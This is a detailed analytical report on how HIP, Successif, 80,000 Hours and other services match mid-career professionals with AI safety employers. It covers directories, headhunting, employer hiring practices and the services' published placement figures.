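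The most useful published result is the count of 22 confirmed hires, about one for every 180 profiles, over more than two years and across every cause HIP covers. The true number is probably higher, since HIP relies on employers and candidates to report hires. But even if HIP had missed two-thirds of them, only about one profile in 60 would have led to a job.

A candidate deciding whether to spend an hour on a profile would learn more from the number of searches, the share of people who received a message in the past year, and the share of those who got an interview. HIP's annual summaries don't include these figures. The profile is still worth an hour of Elena's time, even if the chance that it leads to anything is small, as long as she doesn't treat it as a substitute for the conversations and applications in her plan.

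### Matching and headhunting at Successif

Successif's advisors can match advisees with openings. Employers can also ask Successif to fill a difficult vacancy or to find someone for a project they shelved because it needed unusual skills.

Advisors can sometimes revive projects that employers have shelved. Suppose a think tank wants to know how insurers could price the risk of an AI disaster. It would need an actuary who can write for government officials, but it doesn't advertise because it doubts that such a person exists. An advisor who happens to be coaching one can prompt the think tank to create the job by introducing them. A directory wouldn't have produced this match because the think tank wasn't searching.

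Successif hasn't published a checklist for its recommendations or said whether the employer gets a name, a résumé or a written assessment. Before recommending someone, an advisor may have compared her skills with the role, heard her practice interviews, and learned where she can live and how soon she needs a salary. But advisees have averaged only about two sessions each, so the employer should ask how well the advisor knows her.

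In 2023, High Impact Professionals (HIP) suggested that Successif could use its Talent Directory for matchmaking. The suggestion makes sense because Successif knows a few hundred people fairly well, while HIP lists thousands it may hardly know. A Successif advisor could, for example, use HIP's filters to find an actuary and then interview her before contacting a think tank.

### Headhunting at 80,000 Hours

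80,000 Hours runs the largest of these services and publishes the most about it. It paused headhunting for two years because early data suggested that advising did more good for the money, and because it had too many programs for its size. By the time it resumed, its staff knew more candidates and thought powerful AI might arrive soon, which made a service with quick results more attractive.

The service covers only what recruiters call sourcing, which means finding good people and inviting them to apply or to suggest someone else. 80,000 Hours said in 2025 that it didn't pitch jobs to candidates or help employers assess them. A search now works like this, according to 80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, a job advertisement from summer 2026:

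1. The headhunter talks to the hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes, or reads the manager's comments on an earlier list.
2. The headhunter uses a language model to write a scoring guide for the role, and the system ranks people from a database of more than 16,000.
3. The headhunter reviews the top 100 to 300 and sends the best ones to the hiring manager, along with anyone else who seems suitable.

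This takes two to five hours. For part of 2025, 80,000 Hours relied on a faster version, in which the hiring manager filled in a form and a staff member spent about five minutes checking the model's list. It delivered 100 searches in one quarter that way, more than double its previous record. By the end of the year it had shifted its effort back to searches that a person runs with AI help, because it thought a few excellent lists for top organizations were worth more than many good ones.

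The results of 80,000 Hours' headhunting service have grown quickly. Between 2023 and mid-2025 it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. By summer 2026 it said it had helped place more than 40 people since the start of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it ran 187 searches for 79 organizations, and hiring managers contacted its suggested candidates more than 2,000 times, or about 11 times per search. De Santis says in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that this was roughly three times the usual number of candidates contacted, so the number may be lower in other quarters.

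If 2,000 contacts in three months were spread evenly among 16,000 people, one in eight would be contacted. Candidates' real odds vary enormously, because many hiring managers will want the same few people and most of the others will hear nothing.

In *Talent Database Lead*, another of the 2026 advertisements, 80,000 Hours estimates a one in six chance that the person hired for a job was on the list it sent. About half of the people hired were never in its database, and for its most important searches the share is closer to two-thirds.

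If half of the eventual hires are in the database and a sixth are on the list, headhunters pick out about a third of the people they could have found (1/6 ÷ 1/2 = 1/3). Adding everyone who is missing from the database, without improving the searches, would raise the share of hires on the list from one in six to about one in three, while perfect searches of the existing database would raise it to one in two. Neither is achievable, but the comparison suggests that learning more about the people already listed could be worth at least as much as adding new names. 80,000 Hours plans to do both, and says that much of what makes someone an excellent fit is hard to see in a résumé or LinkedIn profile.

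Someone on a list may also get a job for other reasons. If all 187 searches ended in a hire, a one in six chance of hiring from the lists would mean about 31 such hires in a single quarter, which is high compared with the roughly 40 placements claimed since the start of 2025. Part of the difference is that some searches are still open and some jobs will stay empty, but hiring managers must also have already known about some of the people.

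### Other databases and recruiters

Impact Ops, which provides operational support to nonprofits, also recruits for AI safety organizations. In June 2026 it was hiring a senior recruiter to search for machine learning researchers, policy leads and alignment specialists. In its job advertisement *Senior Recruitment Specialist*, Impact Ops describes a field where the top candidates "aren't actively looking". If so, they are also the least likely to fill in a directory profile, and somebody has to approach them. Unlike 80,000 Hours, Impact Ops also helps design the hiring process, as its *Senior Recruitment Specialist (AI Focus)* explains. Neither advertisement gives placement figures.

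A simpler approach is to run a survey and share the answers. *Fill out this census of everyone interested in reducing ...* asked anyone who wanted to work on catastrophic AI risk, including people already doing so, to share their details with over 100 potential employers and co-founders. An earlier survey, on humanity's long-term prospects, went to over 150 organizations and individuals. This costs very little, but the answers start going out of date as soon as people submit them.

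All of these databases draw heavily on people who already follow effective altruism or AI safety. *500k mid career professionals want to do more good with ...* proposes starting instead with half a million people who have joined a platform for changing careers. An AI system would match their résumés to vacancies and explain in plain language why each job matters. The proposal could reach many of the people missing from the 80,000 Hours database. It would also bring in huge numbers of people who have never thought about AI risk, so employers would need a way to find the few who suit them.

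### When one organization serves both sides

A commercial headhunter usually earns a fee when an employer hires their candidate. Successif, HIP and 80,000 Hours don't mention such a fee when describing their services for employers, and they rely on donations and grants. Their advisors therefore have no commission to gain by pushing someone into the wrong job.

The conflict of interest remains, though, because these organizations report their placement numbers to donors. Suppose an employer asks Successif to suggest a head of operations and Elena's advisor thinks of her. He might play down the long hours to her and her inexperience with AI to the employer. She may also have told him in confidence that she nearly resigned from her last job because of exhaustion. If the employer asks how she copes with pressure, he has to break her confidence, mislead the employer or refuse to answer.

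He also has a reason to be honest, since an employer who gets two bad recommendations won't ask for a third. This protects Elena less than the employer, because she will probably change careers only once.

Separating advising from headhunting would help, but it would also waste what the advisors know. 80,000 Hours deliberately combines the two. *Expression of interest*, its notice for a headhunting lead, described a service built on the advisors' network of candidates. The organization now keeps advising, headhunting and the job board in one team, and it wants all its products, including the automated advisor, to supply more information about candidates. It also wants to be able to explain where each piece of information came from and what permission it has to use it, and its new database lead will have to improve the rules for this.

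Most of the problem would go away if an advisor had to tell an advisee when an employer has asked for help filling a job the advisor is recommending, and had to get the advisee's agreement before sending anything about her. People who use the automated advisor should also know whether a headhunter can read what they type.

### Three ways to fill one job

Suppose an AI safety nonprofit in London needs a head of operations. It can advertise, search a directory or ask people it trusts. The hours below are invented and cover only finding people to interview.

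| Route | Work for the employer | Hours | People it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open advertisement | Write the advertisement (3 hours), then read 300 applications at 4 minutes each (20 hours) | 23 | People who aren't looking, or who doubt that they qualify |
| Directory search | Read 60 profiles (4 hours), write to 12 people (2 hours), hold four short calls (2 hours) | 8 | People who never signed up, or whose profiles say too little |
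| Personal recommendation | Write to ten contacts (1 hour), hold four short calls (2 hours) | 3 | People whom nobody in the network knows |

A recommendation is the cheapest way to assess a candidate because someone else has already spent months finding out what the candidate is like. Some employers pay for recommendations; 80,000 Hours offers £750 or $1,000 to anyone who refers a person it didn't already know about and then hires for its own staff. Even with the bonus, a recommendation can cost less than 20 hours of a manager's time.

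Asking contacts for names is also the least fair of the three methods. Elena has no friends in AI safety, so an employer who asks ten contacts will not hear her name. A directory gives her some chance if her profile describes her experience in terms an AI safety recruiter would search for. The advertisement is the only route she can use without someone choosing her first.

The published figures suggest that employers need more than one route to candidates. In an 80,000 Hours survey about its job board, 45 organizations gave usable answers, and about 21 percent of their top candidates came from the board. The survey also found more weak applications than in 2024. The headhunting lists, as noted, include about one in six of the people eventually hired. These figures cover different employers and count different things, so they don't show which route is better, but each route misses most of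 the people employers want.

A small nonprofit could ask its contacts for names and search a directory in the first week, then advertise the job and invite everyone it has found to apply. All applicants would take the same work test, so a friend's recommendation would get someone noticed but wouldn't decide the result.

Talent directories and matching services don't help candidates if the person reading the profiles misunderstands their profession. In the comments on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, Juliana described feedback that public health workers were too rigid and rule-bound, even though their jobs often involve new problems, little information and great uncertainty. Marta, who runs operations at a hospital, could face the same prejudice however she reaches an employer. A recommendation would probably counter it best, because it comes from someone who has seen her improvise.

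### Why a large directory can go unused

Each new profile makes it more likely that the directory includes the right person, but also gives the recruiter more to read. Suppose a search returns 60 profiles and three of those people could do the job well. If one of the three has already found work and another doesn't reply, the recruiter has spent several hours finding one candidate. Doubling the directory would give her two candidates but also double her reading. A larger directory saves her time only if the filters or labels improve as well.

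MATS Research found a shortage of supervisors, which also makes organizations unwilling to risk hiring anyone who would need much help. These employers want proof of excellence, which a list of previous jobs doesn't provide. Many employers also have more applications than they can read, so they don't think they need a database of more candidates.

Lack of awareness is also part of the explanation. HIP says many organizations don't know that the Top Candidate feature exists. A manager who hires once a year may forget that she has a login.

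The contrast with 80,000 Hours suggests that employers' main constraint is time to search. HIP gives them search tools and knows of few hires, while 80,000 Hours searches for them and gets more requests than it can handle. The comparison is imperfect because 80,000 Hours is better known, has more staff and concentrates on AI. HIP could test the idea cheaply by offering 50 employers with open jobs a list of five suitable people each, leaving another 50 to search for themselves, and counting how many people from the directory each group interviews. If the employers given lists interview many more, HIP should prioritize making lists over adding profiles.

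## How employers assess experienced candidates

A directory or a referral can bring Elena to a hiring manager's attention, but the manager still has to decide whether an operations director from publishing could do the job. Much of the available evidence on how managers decide comes from two rounds of interviews that Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili conducted in 2026. Linnik had built up operations at architecture and IT consultancies, and Ismaili had led technology teams. Both were trying to move into AI safety and had taken HIP's six-week course.

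### The two rounds of interviews

For their first article, Linnik and Ismaili contacted about 20 organizations and heard back from 12. They based their findings on one written reply and seven interviews, one of which was a follow-up. Most interviewees worked in fieldbuilding or governance. The questions were about jobs in operations, organization building and research management.

Four interviewees said directly that personal connections were the most reliable way into these jobs, and all but one of the others implied it. The leader of a small research organization didn't consider hiring a major problem, having just filled an operations post through a referral. Referrals can make hiring easier for employers without helping candidates whom nobody refers.

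The employers disagreed about how much an outsider needs to know. Several thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas good professional judgment takes years to develop. One organization had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions, and was very pleased with the result. One interviewee made the same argument about research managers, but another thought a strong project manager without research knowledge would struggle in that role. Chris, a commenter who used to run a small AI safety group, doubted that anyone learns enough in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring. He also worried that an organization could never promote someone who didn't understand its strategy.

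The follow-up article added 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organization leaders or people who work in recruitment and training. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience. Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated career change they had attempted.

Most of the 18 came to Linnik and Ismaili through the first article, which was about how hard it is to get in, so they had probably had more trouble than average. The follow-up also didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking. Linnik and Ismaili acknowledge that their own experience inclined them to see a problem, and that they started with a solution in mind, a fellowship for people like themselves. Their interviews are good evidence that certain things happen in hiring, but not of how often.

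### Hundreds of applications and empty posts

One organization received 670 applications for a single special projects job. One interviewee said that a résumé got 30 seconds, while another article that Linnik and Ismaili cite puts the time at about five minutes per candidate. Reading all 670 applications would take under six hours at 30 seconds each, but 56 hours, or well over a week of work, at five minutes each. A manager with no recruiting staff will be tempted to spend only 30 seconds on each, which is hardly enough to work out what an unfamiliar job title means.

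Yet organizations leave posts open for months. The most obvious explanation is that few applicants are good enough. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation, which provides office space for people in the field, say that vacancies outside research often draw hundreds of applications, but only zero to five come from people who meet the core requirements. Research vacancies attract dozens of applicants who meet the core requirements.

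Other employers report many promising candidates. One of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance. In a comment on *A plea to the laid off from an ex googler*, someone at an AI safety organization described a flood of qualified candidates and having to turn down people with exceptional talent and passion. These accounts may concern different kinds of jobs, and candidates who are ready for the next stage may not be ready for the job.

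The number of qualified candidates also depends on how employers define "qualified". Kairos and Constellation count meaningful knowledge of AI safety among the core requirements, along with general competence and commitment to the mission. Suppose that 30 of 300 applicants are competent and committed, and that three of the 30 already know the field. An employer who also requires that knowledge has three candidates, while one who is willing to teach it has 30. Whether there is a shortage therefore depends partly on whether Chris is right about how long the teaching takes.

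Kairos and Constellation accept part of this argument. They think organizations can usually hire finance, legal and human resources staff from outside the field. They make an exception for program managers and other generalists, who need to recognize opportunities that a newcomer would miss. They were also announcing a training program for junior generalists, so they had an interest in presenting the shortage as something training would fix.

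Positions sometimes stay unfilled for reasons unrelated to the applicants. Some larger organizations told MATS Research that internal headcount limits stopped teams from growing even when they could supervise more people.

### Résumés and work trials

Employers have good reasons to distrust applications. Linnik and Ismaili heard the complaints they expected about low-quality AI-generated text. They also heard about résumés that matched the job description too precisely to be authentic. One recruiter had called applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own résumés.

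Real experience can mislead employers too. At one organization, people with impressive operations résumés were "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials. A candidate with a less obviously relevant background did very well: they were thorough, showed independent judgment and prioritized well. This is only one organization's experience, but it gives employers a reason to test more people instead of relying on job titles.

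A work test, a sample task that an employer uses to judge how a candidate would do the job, should suit outsiders particularly well. Elena can show that she knows how to rescue a late project even if the employer has never heard of her publishing company. The employers in the first article nearly agreed that a practical test was the best evidence for operations jobs, though they disagreed about much else.

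A work test has to measure the skills the job requires. One candidate's test focused on different skills from those emphasized in the job description. Other candidates faced in-person trials lasting several days, which are difficult for anyone who needs a visa or has used up their annual leave. A two-hour remote task would exclude fewer people. The employer could add a short call in which candidates explain their choices, which would also expose anyone who had let a language model do the task.

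### Signals that employers can't read

Five people on the hiring side described questions about values, which Linnik and Ismaili judged to be mostly tests of familiarity with the community. The questions favored people who had attended its events, completed well-known programs or learned its vocabulary. Three organizations admitted that they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the community. Nine candidates said they didn't know which signals mattered.

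Suppose Marta tells an interviewer that she worries about companies building systems they can't switch off, and another candidate says he is concerned about loss of control from misaligned AI during a fast takeoff. They may hold the same view and care about it equally, but an interviewer who listens for the field's vocabulary will score him higher. In Gáspár's terms, the interviewer has mistaken Marta's lack of context for a lack of alignment, an error the first article also describes.

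A matchmaker told Linnik and Ismaili that employers had asked for candidates with taste, judgment and a unique online presence, without a shared definition of any of them. Two people screening the same candidates can therefore reach opposite conclusions and have no way to settle who is right. They may also choose people who remind them of existing staff. An employer who wants judgment in a head of operations could give candidates five urgent problems and enough time to solve two, then mark them on which two they chose and why.

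Experienced people get equally vague advice. One interviewee with a decade in product development was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. This person also suspected that anyone self-directed enough to build something unprompted might not want to be an employee. Another had started describing the same career differently depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about commitment or competence. That was probably sensible, because the employers in the first article disagreed about which matters more.

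One person who hires in the field said in an online discussion that it was very important for candidates to want to have an impact and to have thought seriously about AI risk and how soon it might arrive, but that knowing the in-group language, people or events wasn't important. Candidates would need to understand the idea of rapid AI development, for example, but not the phrase "takeoff speed", though this depended somewhat on the role and its seniority.

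Two employer surveys suggest this view is fairly common. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers mainly want people who can lead work independently and who care deeply about AI risk. They accept a strong record on similar projects outside the field, provided the candidate can explain in her own words why the work matters. BlueDot recommends its own free 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation, which makes that part of the article less persuasive.

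*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) provides better evidence for the value of such courses. For 80,000 Hours, Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 people running AI safety organizations. Several said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough background for jobs outside technical research, if the person was talented or had one to three years of relevant experience. Respondents also recommended publishing work and attending events. They had particular trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI.

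The leaders' answers make entry sound much easier than it was for the professionals Linnik and Ismaili interviewed, most of whom had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and conferences. Part of the difference probably comes from how Linnik and Ismaili found their interviewees. Competition explains some of the rest, because a 30-hour course may be enough to make Elena a credible candidate but won't distinguish her from the other credible ones among 670 applicants. Barnes also doesn't say how many of the 38 gave each answer, and employers may be more lenient when describing their requirements in a survey than when screening résumés.

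### The dispute over cautious hiring

One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial, more than the candidate would have expected for a higher-level job in another industry. Another candidate reached the final interview after weeks of tests and found that the interviewer didn't know their earlier work. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

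The employers' best argument is that a bad hire does more harm in a team of ten than in a company of thousands. Supervisors are already scarce, and someone who needs constant help takes their time away from colleagues. A careless policy adviser might also damage a relationship with officials that took years to build. MATS Research found that because hiring mistakes are so harmful, employers give the most weight to having worked with a candidate directly, or to a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who has.

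*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of published material on hiring, gives another reason for avoiding experienced outsiders, this one from a grantmaker. Funders usually have to choose between an inexperienced person who shares their aims and an experienced one from outside the community, and the outsider doesn't always work out. The grantmaker thought that qualities such as initiative and shared aims don't depend on experience, so it is usually better to hire someone young and give them time to learn. Zurek points out that the grantmaker also started young. If AI is developing as fast as many people in the field think, the field doesn't have time for new hires to learn.

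The argument against cautious hiring is that leaving a post empty also does harm. Zurek notes that a missing head of operations can prevent an organization from hiring several researchers. A commenter on the follow-up article, who had worked in highly regulated finance, said that firms there accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving jobs open. The comparison is only partly convincing, since a ten-person nonprofit can't move a disappointing manager to another department as a bank can.

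A hypothetical example shows what the dispute depends on. An employer can either hire someone today who has a 70 percent chance of being good, or search for six more months and find someone with an 80 percent chance. A good hire produces one unit of value a month for as long as the work can still make a difference. A bad hire produces none, does a fixed amount of damage and isn't replaced.

| Useful months left | Damage from a bad hire | Value of hiring now | Value of searching for six months |
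|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 units | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 12 units | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| 12 | 48 units | −6.0 | −4.8 |

In the top row, hiring now is worth 0.7 × 12 − 0.3 × 12 = 4.8, and searching is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. With five years left, the longer search becomes slightly better. In the bottom row, a bad hire is so harmful that the employer should leave the post empty, which is worth zero. Someone who shares Rodriguez's forecast should therefore fill ordinary jobs quickly but still be careful with a job in which one person could do lasting damage.

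The example also assumes that six more months of searching produce a better candidate. In the top row, the chance of a good hire would have to rise from 70 percent to about 93 percent to justify the delay. That seems unlikely because, as Zurek says, even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with performance. Much of an eight-month process may also be spent waiting for the next stage. An employer could keep all the tests and finish in six weeks by booking the interviewers before advertising the job.

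One of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees had seen technology companies go further and make an offer to the first candidate who met every requirement. This saves a lot of time, but it only works if the employer has written down the requirements, and many of the problems above arise because employers haven't.

Long processes also waste candidates' time. Linnik and Ismaili illustrate this with 500 people who each spend four hours applying for one job. They spend 2,000 hours in total, and the successful candidate accounts for only four of them. Even if nine in ten applications took almost no effort, the rest would still take 200 hours. Application forms can also take longer than advertised, and one that was supposed to take half an hour contained several essay questions. Seven of the professionals felt that continuing was no longer sustainable. Five had started building something of their own,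 such as a consultancy.

Some of the employers MATS Research interviewed wanted to improve their decisions by observing people for longer, because a three-month fellowship often doesn't reveal who can work independently. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people. These trials would suit recent graduates and unemployed people better than Elena, who couldn't easily take four weeks off from her publishing job. Employers also asked for standard evaluations from fellowship mentors, covering qualities such as speed, communication and independence. These would help people who can get into a fellowship, but employers would still find it hard to interpret a hospital director's praise for Marta, because they have never met the director.

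### RAISEimpact

Successif also works with employers through RAISEimpact, a consulting program for AI safety organizations. According to the funder's description, its consultants help leadership teams find what is holding their organization back and make changes to leadership, management and culture.

Adam Tury and Teo Embers led a Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) event on how to keep working for years on a problem that feels urgent. Their experience is mostly in management and coaching. According to the 2026 event page, *Sustainability in AI Safety Careers*, Tury led software teams for more than 11 years at companies including Amazon and Bloomberg. He has held over 350 coaching sessions with more than 50 professionals, not all of whom work in AI safety. Embers is a former physicist who has coached leaders and founders for over a decade.

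Neither description mentions recruitment, so RAISEimpact probably affects experienced candidates indirectly. If a research lead learns to delegate and can supervise four people instead of three, the organization can hire someone who needs some help at first. Better records would also help newcomers. One person in the first article joined a six-year-old organization that had no record of how it had made past decisions, and had to contact former staff to piece the history together. This is harder for an outsider than for someone whose friends used to work there.

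Successif hasn't published results showing whether any client now hires differently. It is well placed to work on hiring directly, because its advisors hear from experienced candidates about confusing advertisements and badly designed tests. RAISEimpact could add a short hiring review, in which a consultant reads an organization's next job description, asks what each hiring stage is meant to measure, and removes any stage that nobody can justify.

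### Which barriers an advisor can remove

Eight accounts in the follow-up article described experienced candidates meeting interviewers who were still learning to assess their profession. Some of these interviewers were early in their own careers or relied heavily on AI-generated questions. An advisor can prepare Marta for such an interview but can't make the interviewer better at it. The other barriers divide in a similar way:

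| Barrier | Who can remove it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A résumé that employers in the field don't understand | Advisor | Translate job titles and achievements into the field's terms |
| Too little knowledge of AI safety | Advisor | Recommend a short course and practice explaining why the work matters |
| Not knowing what a particular employer values | Advisor, if the employer will say | Ask before the candidate applies |
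| Undefined criteria such as "taste" | Employer | Describe good and bad examples before advertising |
| One post that combines several different jobs | Employer | Split it, or decide which duties matter most |
| Tests of the wrong skills, and months between stages | Employer | Base tests on real tasks and schedule every stage in advance |
| Citizenship or security clearance rules for government jobs | Neither | Look for jobs without them |
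| More good candidates than jobs | Neither | Keep a current job and consider other ways to contribute |

References fall between the first two groups. An advisor who has worked with Marta for months can vouch for her persistence and judgment, but he hasn't seen her run an operations team. If an AI safety organization agrees to take her on, unpaid or freelance work there would give her a referee whom employers trust. One experienced professional in the follow-up article found it hard to get even volunteer work.

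Feedback is another shared problem. Many candidates never learn why an employer rejected them, so they can't tell whether they lack a skill or explained it badly. One organization has tried sending general feedback to everyone rejected at the same stage, which takes much less work than writing to each person. Candidates also withhold criticism of employers, because the field is small and they may need a reference from the same employer. Successif could collect comments from many advisees and pass them on without names. A manager is more likely to change a work test after learning that 12 candidates found it irrelevant than after one complaint from someone she has just rejected.

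A group of employers could go further and agree on a common test. One of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees suggested learning from the former US Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took a single national assessment of skills such as writing and analyzing problems. Every federal agency recognized the result, and those who passed had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has many small employers instead of one government, so they would first have to agree on what to test. Operations would be the easiest place to start because employers already rely on practical tests there. A candidate like Elena could then take one good test instead of six.

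## Published placement figures and budgets

Anyone considering spending months of evenings on these services will want to know how many mid-career professionals got the job they hoped for after using them. HIP comes closest to publishing this figure, because it reports both how many people took its course and how many then changed careers. Successif and 80,000 Hours mostly publish how many people they have helped.

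| Service | Date | Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIP | 2023 | 5 | Career transitions from the pilot course | About 20 participants |
| HIP | 2024 | 36 | Career changes | Not given |
| HIP | 2025 | Over 50 | Career transitions from all activities | Not given |
| HIP | Autumn 2026 | Over 140 | Career changes since the start | Not given |
| HIP course | September 2026 | 97 | Career transitions by participants | 569 participants |
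| HIP directory | 2025 | 22 | Confirmed hires | Over 4,000 profiles |
| Successif | 2023 | 102 | Former advisees | Not applicable |
| Successif | 2025 | Over 200 | People advised, in over 400 sessions | Not applicable |
| 80,000 Hours | Undated | Over 1,000 | People supported in moving toward work on AI risk | Not given |
| 80,000 Hours headhunting | Summer 2026 | Over 40 | Placements since the start of 2025 | Not given |
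| Consultants for Impact | Undated | Over 500 | Consultants given individual support | Not applicable |

All of these are the services' own figures.

### Results of HIP's course

HIP updates its count when it invites applications for a new round. High Impact Professionals' *Fall 2024 Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (2024) gave only a percentage, 33 percent. A comment on High Impact Professionals' *Impact Accelerator Program*, a fundraising page, mentions 16 out of 49 participants, which matches. Later that year, High Impact Professionals' *Winter 2025 Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (2024) reported 26 out of 95. The full series is:

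| Date | Participants so far | Transitioned | Share | Others taking concrete steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, before the fall round | 49 | 16 | 33% | About 16 |
| Late 2024 | 95 | 26 | 27% | 43 |
| Spring 2025 | 143 | 38 | 27% | 70 |
| August 2025 | 284 | 55 | 19% | 139 |
| January 2026 | 359 | 76 | 21% | 167 |
| May 2026 | 359 | 79 | 22% | 160 |
| September 2026 | 569 | 97 | 17% | 215 |

The share has roughly halved in two years. Part of the drop is because the latest count, in High Impact Professionals' *Applications Open for the Impact Accelerator Program*, includes people who had finished the course only a few weeks earlier, and hardly anyone changes careers that fast.

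The first seven rounds, which ended in December 2025, give a fairer figure. In May, High Impact Professionals knew of 79 transitions among the 359 participants in those rounds, and it has since added 18 to its total. The share for those rounds is therefore between 22 percent (79 out of 359) and 27 percent (97 out of 359), depending on how many of the 18 came from them. Someone deciding whether to apply could estimate that a participant has about a one in four chance of making some kind of career transition within a year or two.

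Part of the decline does seem real. In a 2025 memo, High Impact Professionals reported that 43 of the 130 people who took the course in 2024, or 33 percent, had changed careers. The latest total is 97 career changes. Subtracting those 43 and the five from the pilot leaves at most 49 among the 216 participants in the three 2025 rounds, or 23 percent. The comparison is reasonably fair because both counts were made at least nine months after the year's last round.

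As the rounds grew, HIP may have admitted people who were less ready to change careers, or jobs may have become harder to get. HIP may also have begun counting transitions more strictly, since it removed a few old ones during 2025. It could narrow down the explanation by publishing the share of each round's participants who had changed careers 12 months later. It already surveys participants every six months, so this would take little extra work.

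The last column of the table needs more caution. Friedrich and Wasteson Wallén (2026), in *Applications Open for the Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals*, reported 167 people "taking concrete steps" toward a high-impact career, a group that includes skilled volunteers. They should not all be counted as career changers who haven't finished yet. Between January and May 2026, with the same 359 participants, the group shrank by seven while the number of transitions grew by only three, so at least four people dropped out of both counts. For the same reason, adding the two groups gives 55 percent of all participants, but this is not a success rate.

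### Why HIP's totals don't match

HIP's annual totals are five transitions in 2023, 36 in 2024 and over 50 in 2025, or at least 91 altogether. But the course total in January 2026 was 76.

Most of the gap comes from the talent directory. High Impact Professionals' *HIP is hiring a Director of Programs* (July 2025) claimed over 60 transitions across the two programs. Elsewhere, the organization reported nearly 50 from the course and almost 20 from the directory, so the total seems to be the sum of the two.

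Adding the 22 directory hires that HIP knew of in 2025 to the 76 course transitions gives 98, which is seven too many. Several things could explain a gap that small. "Over 50" might mean 55, and the 2023 figure leaves out anyone who found a job through the directory that year. HIP might also have counted people twice if they took the course and then got a job through the directory. Giving What We Can's *High Impact Professionals* repeats another HIP figure, 88 transitions "as of 2025", which is close to the others. This isn't independent confirmation, because Giving What We Can, which promotes giving to effective charities, says that it doesn't evaluate individual charities itself.

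A transition can also be assigned to the year someone took the course or the year they changed jobs. High Impact Professionals (HIP) counted 36 career changes for 2024, but by late 2025 it knew of 43 among people who had taken the course in 2024, some of whom presumably found jobs the following year. The number of participants also varies slightly, from 122 in HIP's summary of 2024 to 130 in the later memo.

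The annual totals also depend on when HIP asks. Late in 2024, High Impact Professionals (2024) told donors it knew of at least 20 transitions that year. By mid-January the total had risen to 36. Some of the increase probably came from people who had changed jobs earlier and hadn't yet told HIP.

High Impact Professionals (HIP) sometimes corrects its figures downward too. In its summary of 2025, it said it had removed a small number of transitions that "did not ultimately materialise", which makes the remaining ones more believable. An offer can look like a success for months before the candidate turns it down, as Moneer did with the think tank.

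In autumn 2026, High Impact Professionals (HIP) claimed a new total of more than 140 career changes, but its notice doesn't break that total down. It is at least 43 more than the course's 97. The directory's confirmed hires rose from 12 in late 2024 to 22 in 2025. If they kept rising by about ten a year, the directory would account for about 32 of the 43. The other 11 or so might come from HIP's self-guided track, or from course participants who reported a new job after the September count.

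### What HIP counts as a transition

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who supported the course, called the early result of 16 out of 49 extremely impressive, but he wasn't sure he would agree with HIP's definition of "high-impact" and asked what it was. Friedrich replied that she looked forward to discussing it with him, but she didn't answer the question on the page.

HIP's other announcements show that the count includes founders as well as new employees and, in 2025, people on nonprofit boards. Elena could therefore keep her job in publishing, join a board that meets four times a year, and count as a transition. Joining the board might be a very good use of her time, but it isn't a placement and doesn't show that a participant who wants a new job can get one.

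HIP tracks contracts as well as permanent jobs. It gives short contracts less weight when it estimates their impact, but the total number of transitions doesn't show how many were short contracts.

Elena would also want to know what share of transitions were into AI risk work, but HIP's summaries of 2024 and 2025 don't give it. The 2025 summary refers readers to the full report for breakdowns. A case HIP described to donors in 2024 shows how hard it can be to classify a transition. The participant had worked in AI safety, then spent three years focusing on meditation. After taking the course, they got a contract with the Utah Office of AI Policy to work on AI risk forecasting and scenario planning. They later co-founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems have wellbeing that matters morally.

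The Utah contract was clearly AI risk work. Eleos AI focuses more on the welfare of AI systems than on the danger they pose, so work there might not count under a strict definition. The participant was also returning to a field they already knew, which is easier than entering it from hospital administration or publishing.

To estimate her odds, Elena would need to know how many participants wanted AI risk work, as well as a breakdown of transitions by destination. Suppose 25 of the 97 transitions were into AI risk work. The success rate would be 25 percent if 100 of the 569 participants had wanted such a job, but only 8 percent if 300 had. HIP asks participants about their goals, so it could publish how many wanted AI risk work and how many moved into it.

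### Successif's missing total

Successif's results would be more useful to Elena because it mainly advises people interested in AI. But its accounts of this advising don't include a total number of placements.

In 2023 a reader asked for case studies or data on what Successif's programs had achieved. Successif could have used the interviews and twice-yearly surveys it drew its lessons from to count how many people had changed jobs, but it didn't publish that number in the discussion.

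Two years later, Successif had advised more than 200 people. It wrote that certain practices had "supported a majority of advisees in their transition success". I think this more likely means that the practices had helped most of those who succeeded than that most advisees had changed careers. The latter would be more than 100 people, a much better rate than HIP's, and an organization that had achieved it would probably say so plainly. The article's four examples are all job offers, so they don't indicate how many advisees changed careers in total.

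Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, first supported Successif in February 2023 and later recommended a further $1,149,000 over two years. It may have seen more evidence than is public, since a funder making a grant of that size can ask for survey results, a list of placements or the names of a few advisees to call. Its public descriptions of the grants give their purpose but not the results behind them.

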